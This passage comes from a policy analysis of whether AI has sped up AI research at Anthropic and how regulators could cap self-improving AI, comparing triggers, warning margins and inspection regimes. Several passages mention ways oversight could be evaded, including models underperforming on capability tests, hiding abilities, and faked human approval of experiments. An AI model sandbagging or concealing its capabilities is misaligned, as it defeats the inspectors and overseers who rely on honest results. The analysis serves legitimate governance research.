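METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, so larger training runs don't explain the change in slope. But training compute doesn't include the chips Anthropic uses for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic scaled up its research compute in proportion to the AI uplift, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

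Redwood Research's formula gives a rough idea of why. When labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

This would also help explain the gap between Cotra's figure and Kwa's. If experiment compute rose in step with labour, there would be no diminishing returns to offset, and doubling overall progress would take an initial uplift of only about 2.5 to 3, close to what the code count implies.

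Tadepalli's argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, which is weaker than evidence of what it did. Even if the company bought the chips, AI may still have been the underlying cause, since the extra chips were worth buying only because AI had made researchers more productive. The distinction still matters in practice because a regulator can limit chips for experiments more easily than it can limit how clever an existing model is.

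### A late gain from reinforcement learning

The most convincing rival explanation for the acceleration is a change in training methods. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares Anthropic with OpenAI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the public capabilities index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when it did so by about the same factor.

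Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the industry-wide acceleration of April 2024 at 90%, almost exactly the size of the one METR found at Anthropic. Hardly anyone credited AI coding agents with the earlier acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough yet. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain, arriving a year later. The frontier isn't moving about 4 times as fast as before 2024, as it should be if AI had caused a second doubling on top of the first.

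METR accepts part of this, since it thinks non-AI factors were important in late 2025, but it argues that AI explains most of the speed-up that remains a year later. METR can't establish this just by showing that the faster pace has lasted, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. Its case must therefore rest largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

In November, however, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and OpenAI measured it before reinforcement learning began. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

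Reinforcement learning can't directly explain that change, so OpenAI seems to have had a second speed-up after all, in a different part of training. But a sevenfold change in slope doesn't mean research is going seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company trains larger models, and OpenAI had been keeping its runs relatively small. Without compute figures for the 13 models, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from better research.

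### Tuning to benchmarks

A company can also raise its index score by training its models on work that resembles the benchmarks. When METR included all developers' models, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, for which METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the later rise is not real improvement. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's own trend the more reliable measure.

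The two readings have opposite implications, and we can't tell from the public data which is right. An overall acceleration of 1.4 would still put algorithmic research just past break-even at the working baseline, but far from Anthropic's threshold.

Pre-training loss is harder to improve artificially by training for particular tests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December alongside its index trend. But Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't measure anything models learn afterwards from reinforcement learning. If much of Anthropic's recent progress came from that stage, its loss curve could look steady while its models improved quickly.

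### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's threshold for acceleration is roughly double the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase. Nine months after ruling out serious risk from automated research, the company announced that it had met this threshold.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case relied heavily on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and measurements that could give earlier warning.

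By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. It also lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvement, according to Benzinga (2026).

The private version of the August report was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording, "less than two", was accurate but did not show how close the estimate was to 2. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

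When METR reviewed the report in November, it rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

Anthropic said in its share-offering document the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, largely agreed with METR but found it hard to put a figure on the speed-up. Later in November, Anthropic announced in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had met the threshold.

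Some critics think this judgement came too late. If METR is right about the July models, Anthropic may have passed its threshold nearly four months before it said so. Zinner criticises the judgement for depending on lagging indicators. But if Tadepalli or nostalgebraist is right, AI may be responsible for less than half of the speed-up, and Anthropic may have said it crossed the threshold when its own definition doesn't clearly support that.

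The requirement that AI be a plausible cause looks easy to meet, even on Tadepalli's figures. The doubling is more doubtful, because the best estimate from the index is 1.9, and the figure is 1.4 when all developers' models are included. On observed progress alone, the odds that the threshold was crossed are close to even. But Anthropic's definition also counts progress the company expects, and it was reasonable to expect a doubling soon because the trend was steepening and there was no obvious bottleneck. Since the threshold is meant as an early warning, declaring it crossed too early is also safer than declaring it too late.

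### What a gate could have known in time

The trend at Anthropic steepened in October 2025, and METR published its finding in November 2026. Part of that delay was avoidable, because nobody with METR's access was looking until August. The measurement itself also contributed to the delay, because after three months on the steeper trend a model would score only about 3.5 points above the old one. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone is almost 7 points wide. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but three months in, reviewers would have had little chance of telling the change from noise.

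Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's formula, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Reviewers with the same expectations would have needed strong evidence to stop an increase in compute.

Even the review of specific models was slow for a gate. METR gave its verdict on the July models 16 weeks after the date it was assessing. If algorithmic efficiency grows at twice the working baseline rate, it roughly triples in 16 weeks, which is equivalent to most of a fourfold compute step.

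A regulator with legal powers could do better than METR in some respects. It could start before there was any sign of trouble, keep staff at each company all year and demand records that METR could only request. It could also read the evidence Anthropic redacted from the public report. But under an international agreement, other governments would be in the same position as METR's readers, and would have to accept that their own companies must stop, or that a rival state's companies may continue, based on evidence they weren't allowed to see.

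The parties would also need to agree on the analysis before anyone saw the data. METR's defensible estimates ranged from 1.1, at which a six-month review keeps up with research, to 2.9, at which it falls far behind. A developer that wanted more compute could argue for the lower estimate and a worried regulator for the higher one, and no one could tell from the published data which of them was wrong.

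## Where to set the ceiling and what it should limit

METR published its finding about a year after progress at Anthropic began to speed up. A regulator can allow for delays like that by setting the ceiling well below the dangerous level of research ability. This gap, the warning margin, has to cover all the progress the developer makes while the regulator notices a speed-up, confirms it and enforces a stop.

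The regulator also has to decide what to limit. Refusing more training compute does little to slow research with existing models, so a ceiling may need to restrict something else as well.

### How large the margin has to be

Suppose AI has doubled the speed of algorithmic research at one developer, and the regulator relies on a lagging indicator, the trend in benchmark scores. The regulator needs six months of data to tell the new trend from noise. Outside experts need two more months, slightly less than METR spent at Anthropic, to confirm the finding. The developer then takes another month to comply with an order to stop.

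If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of g^(d/12) during a delay of d months. The working baseline is sixfold growth a year, and doubling that speed makes g 36. Efficiency then grows about 15-fold (36^(9/12)) during a nine-month delay. If models become dangerous at an effective compute of 10^28, the rule has to trigger at about 7 × 10^26.

A leading indicator can shorten the delay. The table compares the lagging test with a test of research skill that takes a month to run, a month to confirm and a month to enforce.

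| Stage | Lagging test | Efficiency gain by the end of the stage | Leading test | Efficiency gain by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 6 months | 6-fold | 1 month | 1.3-fold |
| Confirm | 2 months | 11-fold | 1 month | 1.8-fold |
| Enforce | 1 month | 15-fold | 1 month | 2.4-fold |

A 15-fold gain equals almost two of the illustrative regime's compute steps. If reviewers also approved a fourfold step during those nine months, the effective compute of the largest permitted run would grow about 60-fold. The regulator should therefore freeze the cap as soon as it opens an investigation. If progress compounds, the margin has to be even wider, because with a return to research (r) of 1.2, nine months would bring almost three steps' worth of progress.

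Anthropic's early policy called for a fixed sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, between a model and a dangerous threshold. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because it didn't think the science of testing was mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. At double speed and the working baseline, a sixfold buffer would last six months, running out just as the lagging test gave its first clear result.

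These figures assume that research doubles in speed overnight. If it instead speeds up steadily over a year to reach double speed, it passes the break-even rate of about 1.5 after six months. To stop it by then, a regulator with a nine-month delay would have to start three months before the speed-up began, when there was nothing to measure. A regulator with a three-month delay could start three months in, when research was at only 1.25 times its original speed. A six-month gate therefore needs a leading indicator, no matter how well research speed can be measured.

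### False alarms and where to draw the line

A skill test gives earlier warning but will sometimes stop a harmless model. Suppose 100 models reach the gates, and 10 of them could speed up research so much that the reviews couldn't keep up. If the test flags 9 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, two thirds of its alarms are false.

Even if such an alarm means only a one-in-three chance that the model is dangerous, stopping is worthwhile if letting a dangerous model through would do more than twice as much harm as stopping a harmless one. Ho and colleagues showed in simulations that lagging tests give false alarms too.

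The bigger difficulty is choosing the test. CORE-Bench, which Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself*, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later. A regulator who had set the ceiling at a near-perfect score would have stopped raising compute limits by early 2026. That might have been too early, because a model can reproduce other people's research without being able to come up with its own.

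A harder test can trigger too late. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a two-month time horizon as the limit, based on how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. Two months is about 320 working hours. Recent models manage tasks of about 40 hours, so they are three doublings away, or about 11 months at the current rate. By then, about two years would have passed since Anthropic's progress began to speed up.

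Some people object that any line is arbitrary because coding help turns into automated research gradually. AI companies are already far into that transition. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's new code. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running the experiments that people ask for. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* published in November by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body.

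AI research becomes automated gradually, so nobody will be able to name the day it happens. A regulator can still set a limit, just as countries set a legal alcohol limit for drivers even though drunkenness is also a continuum. The limit for AI research can be the break-even rate, which follows from how fast reviewers work. Disputes about cases near the limit are likely. A developer could also deliberately stay just below it, which is another reason to leave a margin.

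### Letting either test trigger the stop

A regulator could use both kinds of test and stop escalation if either one triggers. Suppose the skill test misses 10% of dangerous models, the speed test misses 30%, and each flags 20% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either test is enough | 3% | 36% |
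| Both tests must trigger | 37% | 4% |

Recent evidence shows that AI progress can speed up while models are still much worse than people at inventing new techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test of whether a model can invent a machine learning technique as good as one in a recent paper it has never seen. The technique in that paper lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent models achieved only 15% of the technique's gains, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A month later, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

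A regulator who required both tests to trigger before stopping would have let escalation continue. Both results can be right, because AI may greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments without having important ideas of its own. InnovationEval's first version also used only one invention for comparison, so one low score can't rule out other kinds of research ability.

Anthropic's current threshold is met by either models that could replace the research staff or a doubling of progress. Both conditions come too late for a compute gate. Anthropic has considered adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, which would trigger "less demanding versions" of its safeguards.

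That idea suits staged escalation well. An early trigger could freeze the compute cap for three months while outside experts investigate. The hard ceiling would apply if they confirmed the danger or couldn't rule it out. A false alarm would delay escalation by a few months instead of halting it indefinitely. The regulator would have to resist pressure to weaken the early test after several false alarms, especially if the freezes had cost the developers a lot of money.

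### What an inspector would check

There is little agreement about what the rules should restrict. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project begun in 2026, people broadly agree that systems that can improve themselves need a new kind of oversight, but they don't agree on what that oversight should look like. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, part of the same project, asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

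Asking about configurations is useful because a test of the model alone would give the same score however the model is used. A model might suggest code to an engineer who reads every line. Given thousands of chips and permission to start training runs, the same model might run them overnight and use the results to change its successor.

A ceiling could limit a model's capabilities, its use in AI research, the compute available for that research, or how fast capabilities rise.

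| What the rule limits | What an inspector would check | When it gives warning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Results on research tasks | Before the model does research | Tests wear out quickly, and models may underperform |
| Use for AI research | Logs, permissions and interviews with staff | When forbidden work begins | AI research looks like ordinary programming |
| Compute for experiments and AI workers | Chip counters and data centre records | When use exceeds the allowance | The same compute buys more work each year |
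| Pace of overall progress | Dated scores for every internal model | After several months | Noisy scores and disputes about the scale |

Inspectors would need far better information than governments have now. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) summarises a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that policymakers couldn't reliably see how far companies had automated their research and depended too much on what companies chose to disclose. In October, Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) still described a report on the laboratories' self-improvement work as a rare look inside.

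### Limiting what a model can do

Under a capability limit, an inspector would give each new model research tasks before the developer could use it widely. The inspector would need the best available tools, a large computing budget and enough copies of the model to test them working as a team. Only this kind of limit can stop a developer before the model has done any research.

Outside testing is less established for research ability than for other dangers. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities for its system card, but none tested self-improvement.

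A capability limit could fail because a model hides what it can do or improves after the test. It also doesn't account for scale, since a model just below the limit might speed up research more than a better one if the developer ran a hundred times as many copies. The limit alone doesn't stop anyone from using a model that has failed the test, so the regulator needs a second rule to prevent that.

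### Limiting use for AI research

A use limit would let people keep a powerful model but restrict what it does. One example is the red line that scientists proposed in Beijing, which *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites. It would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without explicit human approval.

A more detailed version appears in Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese essay whose title means "When AI begins to build itself". It proposes five tiers of rules:

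- Ordinary research help needs no extra restrictions.
- A system that automatically optimises towards a fixed goal has to run in isolation and keep logs.
- A system that proposes its own hypotheses or changes a model's structure gets limited resources and has to pass outside tests.
- A system that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits.
- Full self-improvement without supervision is prohibited in principle, and every experiment needs the highest level of security and a joint international assessment.

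The essay's main idea is that no single system should propose a change, make it and also judge the result. An inspector could verify this fairly easily by checking which accounts can start training runs, edit evaluations or approve new models. The essay also calls for logs that nobody can alter.

A use limit needs a way to classify systems. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by 35 Chinese researchers, offers one. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the paper's five levels. At the first level, AI carries out improvements that people designed. At the second, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At the third, it chooses what to learn next. At the fourth, it chooses how to adapt after release. At the fifth, it can redesign the improvement process.

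These levels measure how much control AI has over the process, not how fast it goes. The researchers put about 29 of 491 existing papers (5.9%) at the fifth level. A ban on everything at that level would cover those projects even if they had no effect on frontier AI, but it would miss a first-level system that made a leading company's engineers ten times as productive. People can also set the goals and veto releases at every level, including the fifth.

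An inspector would therefore need to check what the self-improvement achieves. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing an updated improver from the same starting points and with the same budgets as the previous version. If the updated improver produces much better models, the self-improvement loop is having a real effect.

Human approval is easy to fake. An employee who approves 200 experiments in an afternoon satisfies the rule without understanding any of them. Inspectors could check for this by comparing approval times with the complexity of the changes, or by asking employees to explain decisions they approved. Inspectors would also need access like that described in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026). In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as employees and no longer had a veto over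 what they published.

Even with that access, inspectors would struggle to recognise forbidden work. A program that makes a company's chatbot cheaper to run may also make training more efficient. A developer could honestly describe writing it as product development, and inspectors would have to judge its effect on research.

### What happens to safety research

A strict use limit would also bar AI systems from safety research. In an August 2026 study from Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Without such help, reviewers could have worse safeguards when escalation resumed.

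This is a drawback, but a ceiling on larger models would avoid most of it. The agents in the study worked on small models, and researchers could continue such work with the AI systems they already have. The regulator could license this work in separate data centres, require the results to be public and forbid the agents to work on frontier training. Developers might still learn things from it that made their main models more capable, since methods that make a model follow instructions better often make it more useful too.

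The study also dealt with failures that people already knew how to measure. Reviewers worry most about problems they can't measure yet, and on the TASTE test models were barely better than chance at choosing between safety research proposals. More capable models may do better. But a ceiling that delays dangerous capabilities by a year also gives human researchers a year to work on these problems, as long as other developers don't use that time to overtake the developers who keep to the ceiling.

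### Limiting compute for experiments and AI workers

A compute allowance would cover both the chips that run experiments and those that run AI researchers. Inspectors could check it with counters on the chips, electricity records and random visits to data centres, without deciding what counts as research ability.

It would also slow the research directly. Suppose AI has increased the supply of research labour tenfold, which is Cotra's rough estimate for Anthropic in October 2026. Under Redwood Research's formula, the developer would have to cut experiment compute to about 15% of its old level to bring algorithmic research down to 1.5 times its old speed. Each further doubling of labour would require dividing the compute allowance by another 2.3 to keep research at that speed. If experiments are harder to replace with labour than the formula assumes, smaller cuts would be enough.

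A fixed allowance supports more AI labour over time. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises Epoch AI research which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. If the cost of AI labour falls by two-thirds each year, an allowance that supports 10,000 AI workers today will support 90,000 in two years. The regulator would have to keep reducing the allowance, using an uncertain estimate of how fast efficiency is growing.

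Developers could also disguise research as customer use. They run models for millions of people on similar chips, and an AI researcher's requests may look much like a customer's. Financial accounts would give inspectors a second check. Linford notes that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at list prices, passed the company's payroll in April. List prices overstate what the work costs Anthropic, but an inspector could compare internal use with earlier months and ask what caused a sudden rise.

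### Limiting the pace of progress

A pace limit would restrict how much overall capability may rise in a given period. It is the most direct way to keep progress slow enough for reviewers to keep up. It also avoids arguments over whether AI, new chips or better training methods caused a speed-up, because the limit is the same whatever the cause.

Suppose the rule held Anthropic to its pace before October 2025, about 15 points a year on its internal capabilities index. After the speed-up, the company was gaining about 29 points a year, so in six months it would gain 14.5 points instead of the permitted 7.5. It would then have to hold its models at that level for almost six more months.

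The excess in this example is only 7 points. If the scores are as noisy as those on Epoch AI's public index, reviewers would have trouble proving a violation in six months. A developer could also train a model to do worse on the tests, or delay training while its researchers accumulated better methods, appearing to comply until it used them all at once.

An inspector would therefore need dated results for every internal model, records of new training methods that the company hasn't used yet, and the legal power to use this evidence. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Other governments would have little reason to trust a pace limit if the company could withhold the proof that it had complied.

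A regulator could combine these limits, using a capability test to decide when to stop and a compute allowance to slow the research afterwards. Measuring the pace of research would provide a second trigger and show whether the allowance was low enough. Limits on use are the hardest of the four to enforce, so they seem better suited to keeping people involved in important decisions than to controlling the overall speed.

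### Developers outside the agreement

A ceiling would be less effective if developers elsewhere ignored it. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If the same gap applied to research ability and developers elsewhere kept their pace, they could catch up with a developer about half a year after it stopped.

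They might also get the chips. Trade data in Stewart's summary suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, $3 billion would buy around 96,000, close to the top of the range Barnett gives for training a frontier model.

Whether a state should go ahead anyway depends partly on whether it expects to keep control of the result. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) uses game theory to analyse the choice of whether to begin self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. A simple example shows why both control and trust matter. Suppose a state values the possible outcomes like this:

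| Outcome | Value to the state |
|---|---|
| It builds the AI first and keeps control | 1 |
| Both sides wait | 0.8 |
| Its rival builds the AI first and keeps control | 0.4 |
| Whoever builds the AI loses control | 0 |

If the side that starts self-improvement has a 50% chance of keeping control, starting is worth 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.8 if the rival also waits and 0.2 if the rival starts. The state should therefore wait if it thinks the rival is less than 50% likely to start. If it thinks the side that starts has a 70% chance of keeping control, it should wait only if it thinks the rival is less than about 19% likely to start. A ceiling is more likely to last if governments believe that self-improvement is dangerous even for the side that starts it and can check what their rivals are doing.

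To help the United States get better at checking, the Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends building a data centre that outsiders can fully verify and funding verification research. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' compute without their cooperation.

Outsiders are a problem for any compute cap, and more so for a ceiling on AI research, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips outsiders need. But the problem would be worse if participating countries continued at full speed, since outsiders can copy or steal their new methods and models. Participants therefore have a reason to slow down even before everyone has joined, though probably not for long if a rival is only a few months behind.

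### Starting above the ceiling

Existing models might already exceed the ceiling when the regime begins, since Anthropic has announced that it met its own threshold. If regulators introduced the illustrative regime now, the first gate would probably fail before anyone trained a larger model.

The ceiling could exempt today's models and apply only to new ones. But at double speed and the working baseline, efficiency grows sixfold during a six-month review. Each compute step would have to be at least sixfold for the review to keep up, and larger steps make one review's results less useful for predicting the next model.

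It would be better to treat the ceiling as already in force when the regime begins. Regulators would keep the training cap where it was and reduce the compute available for AI research until progress was slow enough to review. If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold increase in labour is right, the leading developer might have to give up about 85% of its experiment compute. Ordinary customers could still use the models, and licensed safety research could continue. Companies would resist because the rule would take away compute they already have rather than refuse them more.

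Regulators might also have only months to act. METR thought Anthropic's July 2026 models might already have crossed the company's threshold. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months in research, as they do in cyber abilities, they would match those models between November 2026 and February 2027. Anyone could then download them, and nobody could recall them. Regulators could still limit how many copies a developer ran in a large data centre and how many experiments those copies carried out, but they would have little control over small groups with a few chips.
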